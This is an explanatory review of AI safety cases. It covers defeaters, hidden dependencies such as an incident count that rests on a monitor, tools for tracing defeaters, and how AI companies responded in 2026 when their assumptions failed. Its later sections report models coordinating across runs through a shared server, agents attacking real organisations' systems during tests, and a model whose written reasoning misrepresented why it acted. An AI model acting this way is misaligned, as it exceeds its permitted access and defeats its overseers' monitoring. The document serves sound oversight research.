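Haddon-Cave found that many people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is the same kind of evidence as E4. A long record without a fire shows that fires are rare, but not that the fuel system and the hot pipe are safe next to each other. An argument that treated the two systems separately would have needed a link between them to reveal the danger.

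Besides the missing links, the Nimrod safety case had gaps that anyone who read its hazard list could have seen. When the contractor finished its work, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and another 30 per cent were unclassified. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, a single open hazard would have left the top claim unsupported. The Nimrod case is therefore stronger evidence that people ignore visible gaps in a written argument than that the argument hides them. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes this general pattern as a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate safety arguments and little of it making the system safe.

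Haddon-Cave studied this safety case because people had died, so his review cannot show how common such cases are. For AI, the review is a warning about organisations more than about technology. Investigators could trace the fire to particular parts of an aircraft, but a company may not be able to trace a model's harmful action to a particular assumption in its safety case.

Two other studies looked for weaknesses across several safety arguments. Greenwell and colleagues (2006) classified the fallacies that occur in real safety arguments. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) adopts that classification, which has 18 kinds of fallacy in three groups, and illustrates it with the example of a small drone.

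| Group | Kinds | Example | Counterpart in M's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the reasons do not bear on the claim | 4 | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so it will receive one in the air | M is harmless in a test, so it is harmless at work |
| Acceptability: the premises are not credible | 8 | The battery is new, so the flight will succeed | Each branch is sound, so the whole case is |
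| Sufficiency: there is too little evidence | 6 | The battery has never had a fault, so it is healthy | The company has recorded few incidents, so M is well disposed |

A careful reader can find these fallacies without knowing much about the system. The last one would lead a reviewer to question E4, since a lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence if nobody was looking for them. But the reviewer would not learn from the text that the monitor was what checked for incidents. If E4 said "few incidents in six months of full manual review", the argument would be far stronger but have the same form.

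Gohar and colleagues wanted a broader list that included faults in the evidence and in the system's surroundings. They searched for papers published between 2004 and 2024 and followed citations from the important ones. Many of the papers contained part of an assurance case but no defeaters. The researchers ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including some of their own work on drones. Two of them independently labelled each defeater. They then merged the labels into seven categories and tried the categories on a new system that decides whether a drone may fly.

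The first category contains the fallacies. The second, contextual defeaters, covers assumptions that fail in use because of physical faults, human error, wrong settings, poor monitoring or the weather. The third covers invalid evidence, for instance when a wind-prediction model has no data on air currents around tall buildings.

One of the drone examples closely resembles M's missing link. The claim is that the battery has enough charge to finish the flight, and the defeater is that the battery monitor may be uncalibrated. The claim depends on an instrument as well as the battery, just as G3 depends on the monitor as well as M. The researchers found this dependence, so a reviewer with the right prompt can find ones like it.

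The checklist is less useful for tracing a defeater to other evidence, because none of these three categories covers dependence between pieces of evidence. A reviewer who worked through the list might ask whether M's monitor was reliable and record a defeater under G2 without asking which other evidence came from the monitor.

Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small, that their categories overlap and that existing papers may reinforce familiar patterns. A more important limitation here is that the survey could include only defeaters that somebody had already found and published, so it can't show how many dependencies both authors and reviewers missed. The systems were also mostly physical. A drone battery can't recognize a test and change its behavior, and none of the six arguments can show how often reviewers would miss a dependence that a model was trying to hide.

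### Where an AI system ends

Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that the difficulty starts before anyone draws a link. In the method of the safety engineers at the University of York, where Long is a PhD student, engineers first draw a boundary around the system. What the designer controls usually goes inside, and the environment goes outside. If the boundary is too small, the argument omits some risks the designer is responsible for, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for risks nobody on the team can control.

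Engineers then limit the claim to the conditions the designer had in mind, and usually to intended use rather than deliberate attacks. Long argues that anyone who tries these steps on a highly capable AI system immediately meets unsolved scientific problems that researchers study under the name "agent foundations". This field asks theoretical questions about what an agent is and how it reasons. One strand, according to *Embedded agency as a lens on LLM systems*, concerns agents that are part of the environment they reason about, with no clear boundary between the two.

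The problem can arise in ordinary testing. In *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, Autio (2026) discusses OpenAI tests in which models in supposedly independent runs pooled discoveries by leaving messages on a shared software server. Autio asks whether the agent was the model, one running copy of it, that copy with its tools and memory, or the whole group that communicated through the server. Engineers would have something different to fix in each case.

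In a safety case, the claim that "the runs are independent" could support many test results at once. The debate sketch shows how important this claim can be, since a model can more easily carry out sabotage in small steps if it can coordinate across runs. A diagram that treated each run as a separate system would have no place for the server. Fuel in an aircraft may leak in an unexpected direction without looking for a route, but in these tests the models created the link themselves, after the evaluators had decided what the system was.

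M's company can draw a better boundary without a theory of agency by including the monitor, the logs, the test software, shared storage and the staff who approve M's actions. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers first assess each subsystem, such as a model with its monitor, for harm it could cause alone, and then look for harm that could arise from interactions between subsystems. The second step is the right one for M, but somebody still has to think of the interactions. Long's objection therefore grows stronger as models get better at finding routes their developers did not anticipate.

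### Judgement without an agreed method

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes a more sweeping objection to proposals to halt a company's development whenever outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements about complicated and disputed arguments, and would be under great pressure to let work continue. Westover expects companies to carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

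If auditors have no agreed method, they have no agreed way to tell whether a link is missing. One auditor might insist that M's incident count depends on the monitor, while another accepts the count as it stands. Westover worries that auditors could treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. A company would benefit from drawing fewer links, since each link lets an auditor extend a doubt to another claim.

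The safety case would not cover some dangers even if its judgements were perfect. Westover imagines a magic box that correctly predicts whether releasing a model would cause direct harm. A company that relied on the box could still build a dangerous model, keep it unreleased and have it stolen. Rules that block a release after a bad result also discourage companies from running tests in which the model might misbehave, which leaves less evidence.

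Westover would rather limit AI development directly, for example by barring models less than six months old from AI research or by capping the computing power that companies use for it. Enforcing such limits would not require tracing an argument, but someone would have to choose the figures, and Westover wants risk assessments to inform that choice. The objection is also weaker for a modest claim. The company may be able to show that M can safely draft documents that a person reads before use, even if nobody can show that a much more capable model is safe to release.

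Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, object to how AI companies use the term "safety case". Engineers traditionally use a safety case to model how faults lead to failures and to understand how an application's risks add up and interact. They start from a limit on risk that society has accepted. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that Google DeepMind's framework reverses this by using safety cases to set targets. They also criticise claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined or quantified the term.

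They compare it with safety integrity levels, a scale engineers use for protective equipment. Equipment at the lowest level fails between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it has to act, and equipment at the highest level fails between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of the time. M's monitor missed 10 per cent of staged harmful actions even when it could read M's reasoning, which puts it at the limit of the lowest level, and without the reasoning it would not qualify for any level.

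The complaint about vocabulary matters for missing links because a vague claim has no definite list of causes. An engineer can work backwards from "M deletes a customer database" to the permissions, approvals and alarms that would have to fail, but can't do the same for "catastrophe". Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military uses, and they think a safety case for a general-purpose model is impossible to assess without a particular application in view. If they are right, M's case is at least the right sort of document, since it covers one model in one company, but "internal work" is still too broad.

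### Rebuilding the case from its hazards

Feakins, Habli and Morgan share much of this criticism, but they conclude that AI companies should borrow more from safety engineering. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they list 13 papers and company documents on safety cases for frontier AI and report that none of the work on AI safety cases had gone through formal peer review. They point out that the cyber template gives evidence, but no argument, for the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks. A reader therefore can't see how the developer's procedures are supposed to support the claim.

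Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI researchers concentrate on the decision to release a model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want the safety case to record such choices from the start, including which data a developer removed before training and whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read.

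The method starts with a list of hazards, meaning possible sources of harm. Developers remove the hazards they can, then make the others less likely or less severe. Someone with the authority to do so decides whether to accept what remains, and the team records its decisions in a hazard log. The argument comes out of this work. The paper gives an example for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

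1. The training data contains relevant knowledge, and the developer cannot remove all of it.
2. The developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, but this is imperfect.
3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
4. The person responsible may accept a side effect of the feedback training, such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

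This record would help M's company. If the team had logged "the monitor misses harmful actions" as a hazard at the start, and noted every use of the monitor's output, E4 would have been on the list. The record helps because the team keeps it while people still remember where the figures came from. A team that draws the diagram just before release has to reconstruct those details. Habli and colleagues also count traceability among the established norms that a safety case for AI should respect.

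The paper's case study uses GSN to apply the method to a frontier model. The top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath it are two hazardous events: the model helps someone with weapons of these kinds, or it is deceptively aligned, meaning it appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Each event has separate goals for what the developer does during development, at deployment and afterwards, and the evidence is published research. Some boxes are marked as incomplete or as needing a separate argument about confidence.

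This layout makes it easy to check whether a developer has considered each stage. But it separates deceptive alignment from weapons risk, although the two hazards affect each other. A deceptively aligned model could refuse dangerous requests during testing and answer them later, or hide what it knows about weapons. Evidence of deceptive alignment would weaken the test evidence in the weapons branch. A case divided by hazard needs an extra link to show this.

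The two hazards may also share a remedy. Feakins and colleagues propose deliberative alignment against the weapons risk, and elsewhere cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the same technique cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. If part of that improvement came from models recognising that they were being tested, both branches would lose support. The two hazards are only examples, and Feakins and colleagues plan to develop the argument further. Still, they are experienced safety engineers, and their clear diagram left out an important dependence, so better notation and an earlier start probably won't be enough.

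They also concede that many of the numerical methods safety engineers use may not work for AI models, and that the industry has few standards from which a developer could derive specific safety requirements. This leaves room for the unprincipled judgement that Westover fears, though a hazard log would at least record where it occurred.

### Testing the links by breaking things

The dispute persists partly because nobody has measured how many real dependencies a safety case contains. Studies of accidents cannot easily settle it because, as Wilkinson points out, it is hard to prove that a safety case prevented a disaster. But researchers can test the links in a safety case without waiting for accidents. AI is unusually suitable for this because a company can copy a model, disable one part of the system around it and rerun every test, which would be far too expensive with aircraft.

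A useful study might take 20 AI systems already in use and assign three teams to each at random. One team would write a safety case in the style of current AI proposals, another would follow the hazard-based method from the start of a new version, and the third would write a plain risk report with no diagram. For each assumption, every team would also list the results it expected to change if that assumption failed.

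Other researchers, who had not seen the lists, would then break the assumptions one at a time. They might hide the model's reasoning from the monitor, replace the test software or let separate runs share storage. They would record which results changed. For each method, they would then calculate what share of the real dependencies the team had listed and what share of the listed dependencies were real. With M, hiding the reasoning would change both the monitor test and the incident count, so a team that had listed only the monitor test would have found one of the two dependencies.

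Researchers would need about 80 dependencies per method to distinguish a method that finds 80 per cent of them from one that finds 60 per cent, if each dependency were an independent trial. But a team that misses one dependency in a system is likely to miss others, so the sample should be larger. Twenty systems with ten dependencies each would provide 200.

If the hazard-based teams found many more dependencies than the others, that would support Feakins, Habli and Morgan. If the teams with diagrams did no better than those with plain reports, companies would have little reason to trust the diagrams when an assumption fails. The sceptics' position would be strongest if all three methods missed the same dependencies, because applying any of them more carefully would then be unlikely to help.

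Assumption A3, that M behaves the same when it suspects a test, is the hardest to break on purpose. Researchers could train copies of M to behave well only when they detect a test, then see which of E1 to E4 still looked reassuring. However, a model that acquired this flaw by accident might hide it differently from copies trained to have it.

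## Software that finds and traces defeaters

Tracing the failure of A2 by hand is manageable because M's case fits in one table. A real case can contain thousands of connected elements (Viger 2025, *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*), and one unfavourable research result may affect several cases. Software could help find defeaters, mark the claims they affect, and repair the argument. Current tools can mark the affected claims wherever the case already includes the links. Language models can suggest defeaters, but people discard most of the suggestions. Engineers still make nearly all the repairs.

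### Marking the affected claims

Clarissa/ASCE applies the propagation rules of Assurance 2.0 automatically. Honeywell, Adelard, SRI International and the University of Texas at Dallas developed it as an extension of ASCE, Adelard's commercial editor for safety cases. The extension's validity plugin works out which claims are true and which are unsupported, and shows the result on the diagram.

The plugin treats every reasoning step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to having reviewers tick a box, because a defeater also records what is wrong. But a step nobody has examined looks the same as one that three reviewers have approved.

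A second plugin calculates confidence, using the sum of doubts by default, and users can override its figures. It can also give approximate figures for a case with open defeaters, to show where the case needs work. M's team could therefore see 0.38 beside G0, but only as a guide for the repair.

In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and colleagues noted that the software did not yet support refutational reasoning, which means working out that a claim is false rather than just unsupported. An open defeater has the same effect as a confirmed one, so the gap matters mainly when the company refutes a defeater. The software could not calculate that the defeater was false and restore the claims above it, so the authors had to mark it as addressed themselves.

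*Assurance 2.0*, a project page that Bloomfield and Rushby have updated since April 2026, lists the current tools, which cover logical and probabilistic assessment, defeaters, residual doubts and using a language model to translate claims into logic. The list does not include refutational reasoning, so the gap may well remain.

### M's case as a logic program

Clarissa/ASCE can also export a case to s(CASP), a program that works out what follows from a set of rules. Here is a simplified version of M's case after somebody has recorded D, the doubt that M's written reasoning leaves out what drives its actions:

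```
g0 :- g1, g2, g3.
g1 :- a1, a3, e1.
g2 :- a2, e2.
g3 :- a2, a3, e3, e4.
a2 :- -d.
a1.  a3.  e1.  e2.  e3.  e4.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and a minus sign means that a statement is false. Before anyone raised D, the fifth line would have been just "a2.", which states the assumption as a fact. Now A2 holds only if D is false.

| State of D | Line added to the program | G1 | G2, G3 and G0 |
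|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has investigated it | None | Proved | Not proved |
| The experiment confirms it | `d.` | Proved | Not proved |
| New evidence refutes it | `-d.` | Proved | Proved |

When s(CASP) cannot prove G0, an engineer can find out why by running the opposite query, which returns the unresolved defeaters. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) show this in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*.

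Any gap in the diagram is also a gap in the program. If a defeater applied to the monitor test, E2, instead of A2, s(CASP) would withdraw G2 and G0 but still prove G3, because no rule connects the low incident count, E4, to the monitor that produced it.

Engineers can write extra rules to check for some of these gaps. Murugesan and colleagues label each claim with an object, a property and an environment, then specify which properties must appear together. In their example of a small drone called ArduCopter, one rule required every assessment to have a completed process, and s(CASP) identified a security assessment that lacked one. M's company could require every incident count to come with its detection method and a claim that the method works. E4 would fail that check. Somebody has to think of the rule first, but it would then apply to every later case.

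These checks depend on an accurate translation from English into logic. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025) reports a test in which Google's Gemini Pro translated 285 real claims. It preserved the meaning of 249 and changed or lost the meaning of 36, about 13 per cent. In one, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". If errors were independent, a case with seven claims would have about a 40 per cent chance of being translated without an error.

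Translating the logic back into English catches many of these errors, but it can hide others. If the model wrongly turns "the assessment was performed" into "the assessment is adequate", the reverse translation will repeat the mistake. Such errors would not affect the tracing of A2, which uses only the links between claims.

### Other editors, and repairs

Most safety case software leaves engineers to work out which other parts of a case a defeater affects. ASCE 5.1 supports defeaters in GSN as well as in Assurance 2.0, according to Adelard's *ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality*. Its GSN support follows the SCSC standard, so reviewers still judge the consequences themselves. Bloomfield and colleagues say another editor, Astah GSN, has a more complex form of defeasible reasoning, but they think their own rules balance usefulness and rigour better. NASA's AdvoCATE can build arguments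 from reusable patterns, which helps more with writing and repairing a case than with marking the parts a defeater affects.

Socrates, from Critical Systems Labs, uses a language model to suggest defeaters for eliminative argumentation. In that method, as Viger describes it, an unanswered defeater remains in the case as a residual risk. Assurance 2.0 uses that term only for doubts that somebody has accepted. Two teams could therefore report the same number of residual risks even if one had accepted all of its own and the other had not yet looked at any of its own.

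For repairs, Adelard advertises summaries of changes to a case's evidence, text and structure, from which users choose the updates to approve. Clarissa's synthesis assistant assembles parts of an argument from templates, given a top claim, a description of the system, the available evidence and possible defeaters. Bloomfield describes it as a research tool. It could help M's company rebuild the argument for G3 around a new audit, but it could not carry out the audit.

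### Language models that look for defeaters

Finding a defeater is harder to automate than marking its effects, because the case usually doesn't mention the doubt. In 2024 Gohar and colleagues tested CoDefeater, which uses language models to find defeaters, on two systems. The models found known defeaters and some plausible new ones. In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues tested one OpenAI model on nine fragments of two cases and called the results "relatively moderate".

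In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2024), Viger, Murphy and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 171 defeaters for two industrial cases and counted how many were good. One case covers a car's adaptive cruise control, and the other covers the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage by its own particle beams. In a talk the next year, Viger added a study of practitioners who used the method while developing safety cases.

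| Judges | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the two cases | 171 defeaters | 25% were reasonable doubts or errors in the argument |
| Three reviewers | The same 171 | About 52% were concrete about what was wrong, where and why; about 5% were beyond repair |
| Eight practitioners | Defeaters generated for their cases | They added about 32% to the cases |

A quarter may be enough to make the suggestions worth reading. If an engineer took five minutes over each one, reading all 171 would take about 14 hours and yield about 43 reasonable doubts, or one every 20 minutes. The true share of reasonable doubts may be higher, because developers have a motive to dismiss doubts about their own work. In the practitioners' study, people and the model each found defeaters that the other missed, about 23 and 30 per cent respectively.

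Viger argues that a false suggestion is a safe kind of error, because it creates unnecessary doubt instead of false confidence. That holds as long as engineers read the suggestions. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, automatically attaching all 171 suggestions to a case would withdraw its top claim until somebody had dealt with every one, including the roughly 128 that the developers did not confirm. M's company should therefore keep suggestions outside the case until a person has reviewed them. *Defeater Cards* would give the reviewer a place to record why they dismissed a suggestion.

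The judges also disagreed. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed the marks that two reviewers gave the defeaters for what was wrong, where and why. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of marks on which the reviewers agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. At the low end, the reviewers agreed on the "why" of 42 of the 75 cruise control defeaters, or 56 per cent, but they would have agreed on 57 per cent by chance because both gave mostly top marks.

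Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to do the marking. They trained it on defeaters on which the reviewers agreed and tested it mainly on ones where the reviewers differed. It averaged 0.84 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy, but this score appears to count a match with either reviewer as correct. If one reviewer gives a middle mark and the other a top mark, any answer except the bottom mark will match one of them. The software scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with each reviewer separately. It also gave top marks for "why" to 40 of the 42 cruise control defeaters in the test, so it would be little use for filtering out weak suggestions.

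### The defeater that matters most

Counting reasonable suggestions does not show whether a model finds the important ones. Bloomfield had ChatGPT and Gemini Pro look for defeaters in a report from the Hardens project. Both raised the main kinds of risk, such as faulty tools and incomplete requirements. They found the general class of the defeater he considered key, but missed the defeater itself.

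He also tried to estimate how many defeaters remained unfound, using a method that biologists use to count fish. If one model finds n₁ defeaters, the other finds n₂ and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. The estimate was about 70 using a list of 40, and about 30 using the top 20. Bloomfield calls the exercise speculative and warns that the models are not independent because they share training material. If they tend to find the same defeaters, m is too large and the estimate is too low. This problem was worse in the Delphi panel made of copies of one model.

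A human review gives some idea of what a model would have to match. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the argument, an AI would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm covertly, and this model lacked at least one of them. Two reviewers each searched a branch of the argument for defeaters, element by element, then criticised each other's work.

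Some of their findings were about form, such as undefined terms and missing side claims, and software could probably catch many of these. Their strongest objection relied on events outside the document. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both required only privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls, not stealth. A language model can describe both events, but recognizing that they bear on a claim about stealth is harder.

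The tests with published counts used models from 2023 to early 2025. Current models would probably do better, but they would not settle disagreements among the people who judge their suggestions. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon's 2025 warning that generic searches for defeaters may not replace a proper safety analysis.

### Language models that trace changes

A language model can also look for affected claims, even if nobody has drawn the links. If E4's description mentioned that most incidents came from monitor alerts, a model could connect it to a defeater about the monitor. s(CASP) would need a rule to do this. Viger proposes giving the model the case and a description of the change, then having engineers make the update by hand. In preliminary tests this worked for tightly limited changes, such as replacing every instance of one argument pattern with another. Viger notes the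 risk that the model will omit a critical element.

The closest measurements concern software requirements, which also depend on one another. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) tested 64 prompts and five language models. On an unfamiliar industrial dataset, the method found 85.7 per cent of the affected requirements on average while selecting only 3 per cent of all requirements for an analyst to read. At that rate, it would miss about one affected requirement in seven, and the analyst would have no reason to look at it.

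*DRILS* (2026) adds a check for mistakes by having two AI agents separately list the requirements that a change affects and a third agent judge their answers. For each requirement, the two agents give a reason, the location of the suggested edit and a confidence score from one to five. The method also traces in both directions, since a change to a high-level requirement can make a lower one inconsistent, and a change to the lower one may stop it from fulfilling the higher one. Unlike Clarissa/ASCE, a safety case tool that worked this way would pass doubt downward as well as upward.

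### Safety evidence in a form that software can use

Tracing would be easier if engineers recorded what each test result depends on. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes a standard record for this, called a formal safety assertion. It names and describes a property, and gives the measure used, the value obtained, the evidence and the test conditions. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, ties the record to the exact model or dataset tested.

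Rules then combine the records. In Zhao's example, a chatbot draws on 8,000 documents that are 95 per cent accurate, and engineers add 2,000 that are 80 per cent accurate. The software calculates a new figure of 92 per cent:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.

Other rules are less reliable. When two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, Zhao suggests taking the lower score, 0.6, as a conservative estimate. But if the scores are the shares of attacks each model resists, and the pair is right only when both models are, the pair is guaranteed to resist only 40% of attacks.

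When a file changes, the software follows the links forward and rechecks only the records that depend on it. It can also block a release or undo one. In the example, monitoring finds that the chatbot's error rate has risen from 2 to 5 per cent. The policy calls for an alert above 3 per cent and a return to the previous version above 4. But the paper attributes the rise to users asking about topics that the documents cover poorly, so an older version would probably do no better.

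M's company would face the same difficulty, because the experiment with planted hints changes no file, so every hash still matches and nothing triggers a recheck. The company would have to record A2 as an assertion with its own value and keep measuring it. Returning to an earlier version of M might not help either, since that version's reasoning may be just as incomplete. For judgements that software cannot make, Zhao's proposal lets a release require a review signed by an expert. The evidence for the proposal is a prototype and this one illustrative case.

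No working dependency tracker for AI safety claims seems to exist yet. *Safety Cases Are Dependency Graphs That Nobody Maintains* describes a planned one called Scholion, which would extract claims from research papers and trace what follows when one of them fails. The essay, written by Scholion's developer, reports prototypes of the reading interface and some tracing by hand. It also sets tests in advance. To pass the test for matching claims across papers, the system must find more than 40 per cent of the true matches, and more than 60 per cent of the matches it proposes must be right. The 40 per cent threshold is low for tracing, because a system that only just met it would recover a chain of three links about 6 per cent of the time, if it found or missed each link independently.

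### A trial of tracing tools

None of these studies measures whether engineers with a tracing tool catch more of the affected claims than a careful reader with the same document, or catch them sooner. Scholion's final test comes closest, since it would compare how quickly a safety researcher finds a weakness in a graph and in prose. A larger trial could randomly assign safety engineers to three groups:

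- One group gets the safety case as a document, with the diagram but no software.
- A second gets the same case in a tool that marks affected claims automatically.
- A third gets that tool and a current language model that suggests effects the diagram does not show.

Each engineer would receive four failed assumptions, one at a time, and list every claim and piece of evidence that needs attention. The organisers would already know the answers because they would have broken each assumption in a working AI system and rerun the tests. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) provides a public collection of assurance cases that could be used for practice, but the trial itself would need systems that the organisers can break.

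The trial would mainly measure the share of affected items found, the number of false alarms and the time taken to reach the most serious item. Suppose careful readers find 70 per cent of the affected items and people with a tool find 85 per cent. The trial would need about 120 items per group to detect that difference if the answers were independent, but one engineer's answers are likely to be correlated. With a modest correlation of 0.1 and five affected items per failure, each group would need about 18 people, or 54 in all.

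At least one failure in each set should have an effect that the diagram leaves out, like the monitor's effect on E4. The organisers should score those items separately. A tool that marks everything above a defeater might help engineers find the links shown in the diagram faster but make them less likely to look for missing ones. An overall average could hide that loss.

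## What AI companies did when assumptions failed

In 2026, several of AI companies' assumptions failed, and the companies published accounts of what they did next. These accounts provide a rougher test of tracing because none is a safety case with numbered claims. A reader has to work out which statements and decisions rested on the failed assumption, much as engineers once did with safety cases written in prose.

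A company in this position can revise a claim, which means telling the people who rely on it that it is no longer supported. It can also repair the system without revising the claim. M's company would be doing this if it installed a better monitor but never told the managers who had approved M's access that the old one was unreliable.

An early case closely resembles M's. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught, so OpenAI paused access to it and used the failures to write new tests. The pause suspended the permission that rested on the old tests. But the old tests presumably supported decisions about other models too, and the new tests help with those decisions only if somebody goes back and runs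 them on those models.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a capability threshold called "High" and a more serious one called "Critical". A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 6 August it concluded that it could no longer rule out Critical for Astra, which it had not yet released, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

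The assumption in doubt was that every model in training was still below Critical. Once a model under development reaches Critical, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks during development, even if nobody plans to release the model. Fortune (2026) describes the policy as a commitment to pause development while the company works on further safeguards. Under the framework's requirement, work can continue wherever the safeguards are already good enough. This is closer to what OpenAI did when it paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security requirements and continued the rest.

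OpenAI took these steps before it knew whether Astra was Critical. "Cannot rule out" expresses an open doubt, and OpenAI handled it much as one would under Assurance 2.0, by giving up the claim until someone resolved the doubt.

It is harder to tell how much training stopped because of this finding. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. It gives two reasons for slowing down: the evidence about Astra, and a July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, in which Astra took no part. However, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the pause began in late July. That was before the conclusion about Astra, so the attack must have prompted the pause. The finding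 about Astra more plausibly explains why OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, 22 days after the doubt arose.

The July attack had also exposed a gap in monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated its monitors on the work it considered most dangerous, and they did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI responded roughly as Kelly and McDermid recommend for a damaged argument. It first stopped its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume.

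OpenAI also adopted a rule for highest-priority monitor alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the model to keep running. M's company could use the same rule without drawing a safety case.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model the company had placed at that level. One of the tests behind this conclusion addressed an undercutting defeater. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark, but the evaluators worried that it had seen the problems in training. So they built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

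The same post declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had imposed restrictions when the dangerous capability was only a possibility, but it was preparing to release the model by the time the capability was certain. It could no longer argue that the model lacked the skill to do serious harm, so it argued instead that safeguards would control that skill. In M's case, this would be like accepting that G1 is false and rebuilding the argument for G0 on the other branches.

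The new argument depends more heavily on assumptions like A2 and A3. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to get past its refusals, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated hacking test where OpenAI had planted tempting targets, Sol tried to reach them 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. The hacking result is much weaker evidence if A3 fails for Astra, and the monitor meant to catch what the training misses is weaker if A2 fails.

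OpenAI did not change the ratings of its older models. Astra, the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, so the models that carried out the attack had no Critical rating. Their success against a real company is evidence of what they could do outside a test, but it does not prove that they deserved a Critical rating, since the threshold requires more than a single break-in. OpenAI revised its expectations for the next model, but its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September contain no reassessment of the earlier ratings in light of the attack.

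### Targets that were not simulated

Anthropic had assumed that its hacking tests were isolated from the internet. On 30 July 2026, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during such tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests incorrectly and left the models with access.

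Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported a partial halt to AI training on 2 September in response to this failure. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had described the company's response, which included stronger monitoring, better-protected test environments and new requirements for partners who run models without the usual safeguards.

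The July account also relied on a second assumption, which is M's A2 under another name. Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. The reasoning had three steps:

1. The models often wrote that their targets were part of a simulation.
2. What a model writes in its reasoning shows what it believes.
3. The models therefore attacked real systems by mistake, and the fault lay with the test environment.

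Without the second step, the incidents counted against the claim that the models were well disposed, as well as against the people who had configured the test.

Anthropic withdrew this explanation in a much longer assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September. Researchers had tested the second step by rerunning a model from points in the original transcript and changing the evidence it saw. If Claude Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the target was simulated, clearer signs that the target was real should have stopped it. These signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

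Other checks supported the same conclusion. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of evidence from the incident without the preceding context, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Its internal activity gave weak evidence that some of its statements did not match its internal state.

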